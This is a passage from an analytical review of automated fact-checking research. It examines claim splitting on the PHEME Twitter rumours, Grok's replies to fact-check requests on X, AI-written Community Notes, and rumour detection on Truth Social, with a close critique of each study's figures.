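A system could try to keep the links between parts by checking the whole claim as well as the sub-claims. Sinha and Shrestha (2026) did this in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, their entry to an annual fact-checking competition. The task was to rank several lines of reasoning about a numerical claim and choose a verdict. A small Llama model split each claim into at most two sub-claims. A second model scored the whole claim and the sub-claims, and the system averaged the scores.

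Macro-F1 on the English claims fell from 58.98% to 55.79% when the claims were split. However, the published scores for the three labels without splitting average 57.98%, so the true fall may be closer to two points than three. F1 for true claims dropped from 72% to 65%, while scores for false and conflicting claims rose by less than a point.

The way the researchers trained the scoring model probably contributed, because they gave every sub-claim the same verdict as the whole claim. If the station rumour is false because nobody died, the training data would also label "a fire has closed the central station" as false, although it is true. A model trained on such examples would learn to reject true statements. The result therefore counts more against this version of the method than against checking the whole claim as well as its parts.

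But averaging is a poor way to combine the scores. When a claim falsely links two true facts and splitting drops the link, the sub-claims should score high and the whole claim low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67, so the two high scores outweigh the low score from the only check that includes the link. Requiring the whole claim and every sub-claim to pass would prevent this, though it would also reject more true claims.

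## Splitting Twitter rumours and matching evidence to each part

The tests of splitting described so far used evidence from a search or a fixed document, not evidence matched by hand to each part of a claim. In February 2026, Akhter and colleagues reported a test with hand-matched evidence for complex rumours from PHEME, the Twitter collection used in the 2024 study of explanations. Splitting a rumour helped a model verify it when each part came with its own evidence and correct label. Without the correct labels, the benefit shrank or disappeared.

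The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence has since accepted the study. The University of Bologna's *Paper accepted at IJCAI!* announces an updated version, so some of the February figures may change.

### News from the first days

The evidence comes from an earlier project, *PHEMEPlus* (Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues, 2022), which searched Google for news about 1,972 PHEME rumours. The project used the text of each tweet as the query, because shortened queries found slightly less relevant pages, and accepted only pages that Google had indexed by the day of the tweet. Adding five sentences from the articles to the tweet raised the macro-F1 of one of the project's models, a RoBERTa language model trained to label rumours, from 0.33 to 0.42.

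Akhter and colleagues used a version of the verb-count test to find 423 complex claims among the 1,972 (21%), and kept the 399 with usable evidence. GPT-3.5 split each claim into short statements, and people checked that every statement was worth verifying and made sense on its own. This produced 1,169 sub-claims, or just under three per claim.

Three PhD students then labelled the sub-claims and highlighted the smallest set of sentences that justified each label. On 300 shared sub-claims, they scored 0.81 on Bennett's S, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance by assuming that a guesser picks each label equally often. With three labels, this means they chose the same label about 87% of the time. They agreed less closely on which sentences to highlight, so a different annotator might have given the model somewhat different evidence.

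The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | True | Unverified | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 claims | 193 (48%) | 125 (31%) | 81 (20%) |
| 1,169 sub-claims | 674 (58%) | 398 (34%) | 97 (8%) |

False sub-claims are rare, presumably because even a false rumour gets many of its details right.

### One tweet in four parts

The study's worked example is the Germanwings tweet about a crashed jet with 148 people on board. The annotators matched evidence to its parts as follows:

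| Sub-claim | Matched evidence, in brief | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A Germanwings jet has crashed | A French minister reports no survivors from the crash | True |
| It was carrying 148 people | It carried 144 passengers and six crew | False |
| It crashed in southern France | It crashed in a remote part of southern France | True |
| It was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf | A German jetliner on that route hit the French Alps | True |

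A model can receive this material in three ways. In the whole-claim condition, it reads the tweet and all the news extracts, without any sub-claims. With repeated evidence, it reads the tweet and its four sub-claims, with the full set of extracts repeated after each one. With aligned evidence, each sub-claim comes with only the passage matched to it in the table. The model must then call the whole tweet true or false.

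Aligned evidence is shorter, but it can leave out useful information. The full set of extracts gives the death toll as 150 several times. The matched passage gives no total, so the model has to add 144 and 6 to see that 148 is wrong. If the model is given the label "false", it doesn't need to do this addition.

The evidence in the example also differs slightly from what a verifier would have had when the tweet appeared. Akhter and colleagues give a formula that limits the evidence to articles published before the tweet, but elsewhere they describe a window of two days around each event. One extract reports that rescuers had stopped work for the night, which must have been hours after the first tweets about the crash.

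### Alignment helped only with correct labels

Akhter and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, on the 274 claims labelled true or false.

| Evidence | Labels on sub-claims | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | No sub-claims | 0.564 | 0.61 |
| Repeated | None | 0.581 | 0.63 |
| Repeated | Correct | 0.587 | 0.61 |
| Aligned | None | 0.549 | 0.62 |
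| Aligned | Correct | 0.627 | 0.66 |

A system that always answered "true" would have a macro-F1 of 0.41 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

Splitting with aligned evidence and correct labels was clearly better than checking the whole claim, correcting about two errors for each new one it introduced. The gain came from combining the two. Correct labels added 0.078 to macro-F1 with aligned evidence but only 0.006 with repeated evidence. Without labels, aligned evidence gave a lower macro-F1 than repeated evidence, and lower than no splitting. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion by Akhter and colleagues that matching evidence to the parts is the main obstacle to splitting.

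The two measures together indicate which errors changed. Given 193 true and 81 false claims, only one pair of error rates fits each row of the table, at least approximately:

| Condition | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 54% | 68% |
| Aligned, no labels | 45% | 79% |
| Aligned, correct labels | 65% | 67% |

With aligned evidence alone, the model caught more false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones, which lowered macro-F1 even though balanced accuracy rose slightly. Adding the correct labels led it to accept many of the true claims it had been rejecting. Annotators often had nothing to highlight for an unverified sub-claim, and the model may have been stricter without the labels because it treated that gap as a sign that the claim was false.

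Two features of the set-up make the comparison harder to interpret. The whole-claim prompt tells the model not to demand perfection and allows a claim to be true when some evidence is missing, but the printed prompts for sub-claims include neither instruction. The repeated condition makes the input very long, since a claim with four parts comes with four copies of the same articles, and the researchers cut off anything beyond about 41,000 tokens (word fragments). Listing the sub-claims once, followed by one copy of the evidence, would show whether the problem is poor matching or input length.

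The results also come from a single model. Akhter and colleagues first tried Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning, but neither could handle the structured input.

### A larger loss on fact-checkers' claims

Akhter and colleagues also used two datasets of other claims to test whether the pattern held outside breaking news. Neither dataset has hand-matched evidence or labels for sub-claims, so the researchers could only compare using the whole claim with using unlabelled sub-claims and the same evidence repeated for each.

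| Dataset | Complex claims | Macro-F1, whole claim | Macro-F1, split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM-Fact | 1,181 | 0.755 | 0.688 | −0.067 |
| COVID-Fact | 163 | 0.737 | 0.725 | −0.011 |

Balanced accuracy also fell, by 0.033 on MMM-Fact and 0.003 on COVID-Fact. (These are differences between the printed scores. The study itself gives the MMM-Fact loss as 0.038 in one place and 0.052 in another, and the COVID-Fact loss as 0.033.)

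The loss on MMM-Fact is the study's strongest evidence against splitting a claim and repeating the evidence. The same treatment slightly raised macro-F1 on the Twitter rumours, from 0.564 to 0.581, so it does not always do harm. The type of evidence may explain the difference. *MMM-Fact* (Xu and Ding, 2025) collected claims from four fact-checking organisations and the financial news site Nasdaq, and took its evidence from sentences with links in the published articles. A fact-checker has usually chosen those sentences to settle the whole claim, so splitting it helps the model little and may separate the argument from its conclusion.

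The claims Akhter and colleagues took from MMM-Fact also average only two sub-claims each. There may have been little complexity for splitting to resolve.

### Why correct labels were not enough

The best score on the Twitter rumours, 0.627, is surprisingly low given that the model had the correct label for every part and evidence that people had selected to justify it. It still rejected about a third of the true claims and accepted about a third of the false ones.

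Part of the explanation may be the prompt's instructions to treat the labels as hypotheses and weigh sub-claims by importance. These instructions make sense when the labels are predictions, but they can lead the model to overrule the labels when it is given correct ones.

The model may also be bad at combining parts. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, found this weakness in verifiers of scientific claims. They wrote false claims whose most prominent part agrees with the evidence while a less prominent part contradicts it. All eight commercial models they tested rejected a smaller share of these than of ordinary false claims, by 2 to 27 percentage points. Gemini 3.0 Flash, for example, rejected 87% of ordinary false claims about charts but only 61% of the partly supported ones.

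Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently help. Explaining how the facts fit together did help on clinical trials and scientific tables, so the difficulty there was in combining them. But the claims in Liu and colleagues' study depend on relations between pieces of evidence, while many rumours list separate facts. Qwen also made errors in both directions on the rumours, which would be odd if it simply followed the most prominent part of each one.

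Third, a claim's label may not follow from the labels of its parts. Zubiaga and colleagues had journalists label PHEME's stories after a consensus had emerged about the facts, but the labels for the parts depend on news from the first days. A rumour could therefore be labelled "false" in PHEME even if early articles contradicted none of its parts.

A tweet can deny the rumour whose label it carries. In *Assessing the Reasoning Abilities of ChatGPT in the Context of Claim Verification*, Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024) discuss a tweet from the Sydney siege that says the city's airspace was not closed and police did not arrest a second suspect. They treat the rumour as false and the tweet as true. If such a tweet takes the rumour's label, the claim counts as false even though all its parts can be true.

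The Germanwings tweet has the opposite mismatch, since it is labelled "true" although one part is false. A model that ignored the passenger count and judged the tweet by its main part would match the label, but Liu and colleagues count this approach as a failure.

Applying a fixed rule to the correct part labels would help separate these explanations and would need no new annotation. If the strict rule reproduced most of the claim labels, the model must be combining the parts badly. If neither the strict rule nor the share rule scored much above 0.627, the problem would more likely be the claim labels. Akhter and colleagues had the language model combine the parts in every condition and left this comparison for future work.

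Other recent systems use fixed rules. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that asks several independent models about each part of a claim and combines their answers with a Bayesian formula that limits how far any single answer can change the result. The checker records every step, and the paper traces each of 29,320 verdicts to the stage that decided it. A similar record for the Twitter rumours would show whether an error came from judging a part or from combining the parts.

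A fixed rule can still go wrong if the evidence for different parts comes from different events. One article might report a fire that closed a central station, while another reports two deaths in a fire elsewhere. Each part of the station rumour would then have matching evidence, although no article supports the whole rumour. Dey and Collomosse (2026) call this patchwork aggregation in *The Warrant Gap*.

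Their system splits claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. Judging these parts separately lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 percentage points. In the ten comparisons where splitting lowered accuracy, rechecking the extracted evidence against the full claim recovered about half of the loss on average. A final rule with fixed thresholds then raised accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons, but only three of the gains were statistically significant. For the Twitter rumours, Qwen's input also included the whole tweet, but there was no separate step for checking the matched evidence against the full claim.

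### When the model supplies its own labels

A working system has no correct labels, so Akhter and colleagues also tested predicted ones. One set came from Qwen3-14B and the other from a graph neural network adapted from the verifier in the 2024 study. Qwen predicted the sub-claim labels better, with a macro-F1 of 0.57 against 0.46 for the network. Both sets of labels then went to Qwen for the final verdict.

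| Source of labels | Macro-F1, aligned evidence | Macro-F1, repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.596 ± 0.036 | 0.434 ± 0.044 |
| Graph neural network | 0.584 ± 0.120 | 0.442 ± 0.049 |

With repeated evidence, both scores are close to what a system would get by always answering "true". Balanced accuracy was 0.44 in both cases, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. A system that has only claim-level evidence would probably do better without its own labels, since unlabelled sub-claims scored 0.581.

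The size of that gap is uncertain because the tests used different sets of claims. The scores with correct labels and with no labels cover all 274 claims, while those with predicted labels cover only the test portion, which has about 39 true claims and 16 false ones. Changing the verdict on one false claim moves balanced accuracy by three percentage points, so the apparent drop from 0.627 to 0.596 when Qwen's labels replace the correct ones under aligned evidence is too small to interpret.

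Predicted labels did much less damage with aligned evidence than with repeated evidence, perhaps because the model could check a doubtful label against a short passage instead of having to find that passage among several articles. The prompts may matter too. The aligned-evidence prompt includes an explicit warning against trusting the labels, while the printed prompt for repeated evidence only includes an instruction to treat the sub-claims as hypotheses.

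The aligned condition is also not fully realistic, because its final step used the annotators' highlights, even though Qwen and the network predicted the labels without them. A live system would have to find the matching passages itself, and its mistakes there would add to its labelling mistakes.

### What abstaining on a part does

Akhter and colleagues argue that it is safer for a verifier to abstain on a sub-claim than to give a wrong answer. Their graph neural network abstained much more often than Qwen and rarely called a sub-claim false. The published rates correspond to these counts for 240 sub-claims:

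| | Qwen3-14B | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "unverified" | 38 (16%) | 84 (35%) |
| Answered "false" | 58 | 13 |
| "False" answers that were correct | 16 | 2 |
| Recall for false sub-claims | 16 of 51 (31%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |

Suppose a true rumour has three parts, and the verifier cannot find the evidence for one of them. If it labels that part false, that label gives the final model a reason to reject the rumour. If it abstains, the other two labels still point to "true", and the final model can check the evidence directly. About 70% of the claims in the test were true, so a verifier that avoids wrongly labelling things false has an advantage.

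The same caution does harm when a rumour has one false part. Abstaining on that part removes the only label that counts against the rumour, and the two remaining labels suggest that it is true. A verifier that finds only 4% of false sub-claims gives almost no warning of such rumours. This is a serious weakness in rumour verification, where missing a false rumour can be the more harmful mistake.

With aligned evidence, the network's labels led to a slightly lower score than Qwen's, and the score varied far more between runs, so the results do not show that abstention produced better verdicts. They do suggest that the network's labels harmed the verdicts less than one would expect from its poor accuracy on sub-claims. However, the two verifiers also differ in ways other than abstention, so this comparison cannot isolate its effect. A better test would vary how readily a single verifier abstains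 and measure the effect on true and false rumours separately.

The recall figures also conflict with the dataset's own breakdown. They imply that 51 of the 240 sub-claims in the test portion were false (21%), but the breakdown gives about 21 (9%). The counts behind the table work out at 49% true, 30% unverified and 21% false, which is almost exactly the mix of labels for whole claims in the test portion. The researchers may have mistakenly scored each sub-claim against the label of its parent claim.

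The published macro-F1 scores are further evidence that the labels were mixed up. The counts imply scores of about 0.38 for Qwen and 0.31 for the network, far below the 0.57 and 0.46 reported for the same task. If the labels were mixed up, the recalls of 31% and 4% do not measure how many false sub-claims each verifier found.

The network was more cautious than Qwen regardless of those labels, abstaining about twice as often and answering "false" less than a quarter as often. If only 21 sub-claims were false, at least 37 of Qwen's 58 "false" answers were wrong. These errors may help explain why Qwen's labels did so much harm when the evidence was hard to search.

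### Rumours that stayed unverified

Akhter and colleagues dropped the 125 unverified claims from the test of final verdicts because the collected articles typically did not support that label. Sub-claims could still be labelled unverified, but the model had to call every whole claim true or false, so it got no credit for carrying justified doubt about one part into the final verdict.

Dropping these claims also makes the test unlike live verification, where a system can't know in advance which rumours will be resolved. The early news may also have contained too little evidence to settle some of the 274 remaining claims.

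The hardest rumours to label in these data are the unverified and false ones. In the 2022 tests with news evidence, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.28 for unverified rumours, 0.38 for false ones and 0.60 for true ones. Two other models did worst on false rumours. In the 2024 study of ChatGPT's reasoning, GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 27 of 30 true rumours from PHEME, but 14 of 34 unverified ones and 7 of 25 false ones.

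When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to think step by step, it recognised 22 of the 34 unverified rumours, but its score on true ones fell to 17 of 30. A test with only two answers cannot show this trade-off. A verifier that scored well on the 274 claims might still give confident verdicts on most of the 125 that Akhter and colleagues left out.

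## Fact-check requests answered on social platforms

A public assistant has to respond to whatever users ask about, including unresolved rumours that a researcher could leave out of a test. On X, formerly Twitter, anyone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and usually get an answer from Grok, the platform's AI assistant, in about a minute. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied such requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a mixed answer on a fifth of the posts, so the share of questioned posts that were accurate depends on how one counts those posts.

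### What Grok answered

Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10% of replies to Grok that contained phrases such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 requests about 39,186 posts. They excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, leaving 29,294 posts, and recovered at least one answer from Grok for 24,439 of these. A small Claude model then sorted the answers.

| Grok's verdict | Share of answered posts |
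|---|---|
| True | 40.0% |
| False | 37.9% |
| Mixed | 20.0% |
| Declined to judge | 2.1% |

All the requests come from X. For comparison, the researchers looked up the same posts in Community Notes, where volunteers write and rate short corrections, and counted the published verdicts of 39 fact-checking organisations.

The "mixed" category is the least reliable. Claude's instructions were to label an answer "true" if Grok affirmed the claim with minor caveats and "false" if Grok mostly rejected it, so some answers that found fault with one part of a post are labelled "true" or "false". The "mixed" category also includes non-committal answers. When two people sorted 100 answers by hand, one labelled 14 "mixed" and the other 19, compared with Claude's 21. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an answer was mixed or took a side.

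Grok rarely declined to judge, although many rumours cannot be settled in their first hours. The hand count suggests that the 2.1% rate of declining is too low, since the two people labelled 7 and 6 of the 100 answers "declined" and Claude labelled only 1. But even the higher counts are small. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most users had no easy way to check which part of a post the evidence supported.

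Grok's verdicts also can't be treated as ground truth. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 58% of verdicts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59% of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from posts that are hard to judge.

### The central claim and the whole post

Wack and Warren tested whether another system would reach the same verdicts as Grok. They drew 200 requests from each of Grok's true, false and mixed groups and gave the posts to a model from the AI search company Perplexity. The model searched the web without seeing Grok's answers, and they asked it for two judgements.

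One field records whether the post's central claim is true, as "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". Loose wording, rounded figures, peripheral errors and missing context don't count against the claim. The other field records a stricter overall verdict, which can also be "mixed" if the post is partly wrong, or accurate but misleading. Under the prompt's rules, the model must not let the overall verdict change its answer about the central claim.

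Suppose someone posts on a Thursday, "Central station has closed after a fire and won't reopen until Monday." The fire and the closure are real, but the operator plans to reopen the station that evening. The correct answer in the central field is "yes", and the overall verdict should be "mixed". However, the post also fits the prompt's definition of "true", which is that the central claim is substantially accurate.

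| Answer shown to users | Who is served | Who may be misled |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the central claim is true" | Someone about to leave for the station | Someone with a ticket for Saturday, who cancels the trip |
| "Mixed" | The Saturday traveller, who has a reason to look further | Someone about to leave, who thinks the closure is in doubt |

Under the strict rule, the post is false, which is the worst answer for the traveller about to leave. One sentence saying that the station is closed but should reopen tonight would help both travellers. Grok can write that sentence because it replies in ordinary prose, but any study that reduces the reply to one label loses this detail.

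The two fields work best when a post has an obvious central claim and some surrounding detail. They offer little help with the earlier rumour of a station closure and two deaths, because the prompt doesn't say how to choose a central claim when both parts matter.

Wack and Warren do not report how often the two fields disagreed. They do report how Perplexity judged the central claim in each of Grok's groups:

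| Grok's verdict | Central claim true | Central claim false | Mixed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 149 | 28 | 2 | 21 |
| False | 36 | 142 | 0 | 22 |
| Mixed | 100 | 67 | 3 | 30 |

The central field does not allow "mixed" as an answer, so the five results in that column may come from the overall verdict. They are too few to affect the rest of the table.

Perplexity rated the central claim true in 60% of the mixed cases it could settle. The study's main finding, that Grok rated 51.4% of questioned posts true, excludes all mixed posts. Including them would put the share of true posts at about 53% if they were divided at Perplexity's rate, or about 41% if none counted as true. So the conclusion that users doubt accurate and inaccurate posts about equally often holds if one judges posts by their central claim, but not if every part has to be right.

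### Corrections on posts that Grok called true

Community Notes volunteers wrote no note of any kind on 89.6% of the posts that Grok judged true. They wrote a note calling the post misleading on 10.0%, but only 1.6% displayed one, compared with 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false.

Volunteers can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent ordinary users from seeing such notes, so a note cannot publicly confirm that a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 of these notes on the questioned posts. Raters marked them "helpful" more often than notes that called a post misleading (61% of ratings against 50%), so low ratings do not explain why they do not appear.

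The notes that did appear on "true" posts show what happens when different systems apply different rules. Wack and Warren had a Claude model classify all 171 of them, without a human check. In 98 cases, the note called the central claim false, so it contradicted Grok outright. In 64 cases (37%), the note accepted or did not dispute the central claim, and objected to something else:

- 35 objected to the framing or to what the post implied.
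- 11 added missing context.
- 10 pointed out that events had overtaken the post.
- 8 corrected a subsidiary detail.

Wack and Warren treat these notes as possible misapplications of the system, because X shows them only on posts that a volunteer has called misleading. That seems too harsh for at least some of them. One note first granted that "the core story is true" and then corrected two lesser facts, the kind of answer that would help both travellers in the station example. But a reader who sees only that X has attached a correction may assume the whole post is wrong.

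These notes are of limited use for breaking news because they tend to appear late. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Among posts that eventually displayed a note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, and only 6% displayed one before that request.

### AI-written notes and the errors they skip

X has allowed AI programs to propose Community Notes since September 2025, although human raters still decide which notes appear. The largest of these programs, X's own Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Replies such as "@grok is this true?" help determine which posts Community Writer considers. Users can also press a button to request a note, a feature that *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based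 Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) dates to June 2024.

These programs apply a version of the central-claim rule before they write a note. One of the Community Writer's two models has instructions to consider whether a post's inaccuracies are substantive enough for readers to value a note. Li and Bakker (2026) ran a separate program on X for three months, described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They instructed it to focus on a post's main claims, "not trivial errors", and to write no note if unsure.

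Users can't see the mistakes that result from this use of the rule. If a note-writing program classifies the reopening date in the station post as trivial, no note appears, and the Saturday traveller can't tell whether anyone checked the post. A user can at least read a Grok reply that calls the post true and object to it.

Li and Bakker's data give a rough idea of how much their program missed. It classified 29% of the posts it received as not needing a note. Human volunteers wrote notes on 39% of those posts, and raters approved a human note for display on 8% of them. Some of these notes may have corrected details that the program treated as trivial, while others may have concerned jokes or opinions that it classified differently. Li and Bakker do not separate these two kinds of note.

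Raters usually liked the notes that the program did write. Li and Bakker compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters across the political spectrum marked the AI notes "helpful" more often. The most common complaint about both kinds of note was "missing key points". On posts with both kinds, it accounted for 38% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes and 39% of those of human notes, so the AI notes were apparently no more incomplete than the human ones. But the complaint covers any omission, so it doesn't show how often a note answered one part of a post and ignored another.

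Raters' approval matters even more because Miller and colleagues train the Community Writer on it. One of its models was trained on notes that people had found helpful, another predicts whether raters will approve a draft, and a third deletes notes whose early ratings are poor. If raters tend to approve a clear correction of one part of a post without checking the rest, the Community Writer will learn to write such corrections. Miller and colleagues do not test whether this happens.

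No 2026 evaluation of Grok, Perplexity or AI-written notes appears to compare posts that make several claims with posts that make one. Wack and Warren break down their results by topic, Li and Bakker by topic and by whether a post has images or video, and Miller and colleagues by topic and by user demand for a note. None of them reports separate results for breaking news, though both papers on AI notes suggest that humans have an advantage on fast-moving events. Comparing posts by number of claims would be fairly easy because Wack and Warren have released the identifiers and verdicts for their posts. A researcher could retrieve the texts, count the claims in each, and check whether Grok's mixed verdicts and its disagreements with Perplexity are concentrated in posts with several claims.

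*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audits Reddit Answers, a public assistant that summarises users' comments in reply to a question. The audit splits the assistant's answers into single claims and checks 2,000 of them against the comments, because a verdict on a whole sentence would hide which part had support. An audit of fact-check requests would also have to split the post that the user asked about.

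### Many claims and one false fact

News articles usually make more claims than posts do. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models produce misleading news articles, then had a judge model rate how hard each would be to verify. The ratings cover five properties: how checkable the claims are, how much harm they could do, how credible the sources look, how closely the text resembles real journalism, and how much work checking would take.

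The number of claims is not one of the benchmark's five scored criteria. It affects the scores only indirectly, since the top score for checkability requires many separate factual assertions, and the top score for work requires several claims that each need an expert. The benchmark therefore can't show how much harder an article becomes to verify with each added claim.

One of its useful examples is an article that correctly reports that the US Federal Reserve held interest rates at 5.25–5.50% in March 2024. A fact-checking program examined five of the article's claims and found support only for that one. The article also gives the wrong inflation measure, describes an economist as chairman of an advisory board when he or she is only a member, reports a dissenting vote that didn't happen, and gets three employment figures wrong. The article could pass as true if judged by its central claim,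 but it would score ⅕ under the share rule and is false under the strict rule.

The reverse case is harder to catch. Two methods told models to take a real article and change a single fact. The fact-checking program found support for 76% and 83% of the claims in the altered articles, compared with about 96% in the originals. At those rates, someone who checked three claims at random would find all three supported about half the time. Yet the judge rated these two groups as needing the least work to verify of the 14 combinations of task and method. It had only the text, and an article made mostly of traceable facts looks easy to check.

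Thorough checking is also expensive. The program is instructed to split each article into 10 to 20 claims and search for evidence on each. Huang and colleagues estimate that this costs an average of 18 cents per article, about 12 times the cost of generating it, or 169 times for the cheapest generator. They do not report the cost per claim, but web searches made up about two-thirds of the total, so a platform could save a lot by checking only the central claim.

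### When one false part is enough

In *Beyond the "Truth"*, Casanova and Alvarez (2026) also avoided splitting, because of the cost, but chose almost the opposite rule. They searched nearly 15 million posts on Truth Social, the platform owned by Donald Trump's media company, for rumours about the 2024 US election. They use "rumour" to mean a falsehood, and they count a post as one if it directly contradicts at least one fact on a list published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

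A post that correctly reports a long queue at a polling station and adds that the mail-in ballots there were fraudulent would therefore count as a rumour. This makes sense for measuring how far election falsehoods spread, because the accurate report of the queue does not make the fraud claim harmless. But if a user asked whether the post was true, the same label would mislead them about the queue.

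A trained classifier and a keyword list first cut the posts to about 7% of the total. GPT-4o mini then answered two questions about each remaining post: whether the post was a rumour on a given list, and whether it was certain that the post matched at least one of the listed rumours. Each post got a single label, with no record of which part was false. Casanova and Alvarez argue that splitting every post into claims would add much cost for little gain, but they did not test this.

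One annotator checked 250 posts that the system had flagged and 250 that it had not. Of the flagged posts, 27 (11%) were not rumours under the study's definition. Most of these were vague, such as a complaint that an election system was open to manipulation. The annotator found no rumours among the 250 unflagged posts, which Casanova and Alvarez describe as perfect recall.

That claim is much too strong. Finding no rumours in a random sample of 250 unflagged posts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the system would have missed about 177,000 rumours among more than 14 million unflagged posts, while flagging only about 99,000 posts. The missed rumours could plausibly include posts with one false part among several true ones, since the classifier scores each post as a whole. Checking a larger sample of unflagged posts, chosen to include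 many with several claims, would show whether the system misses them.
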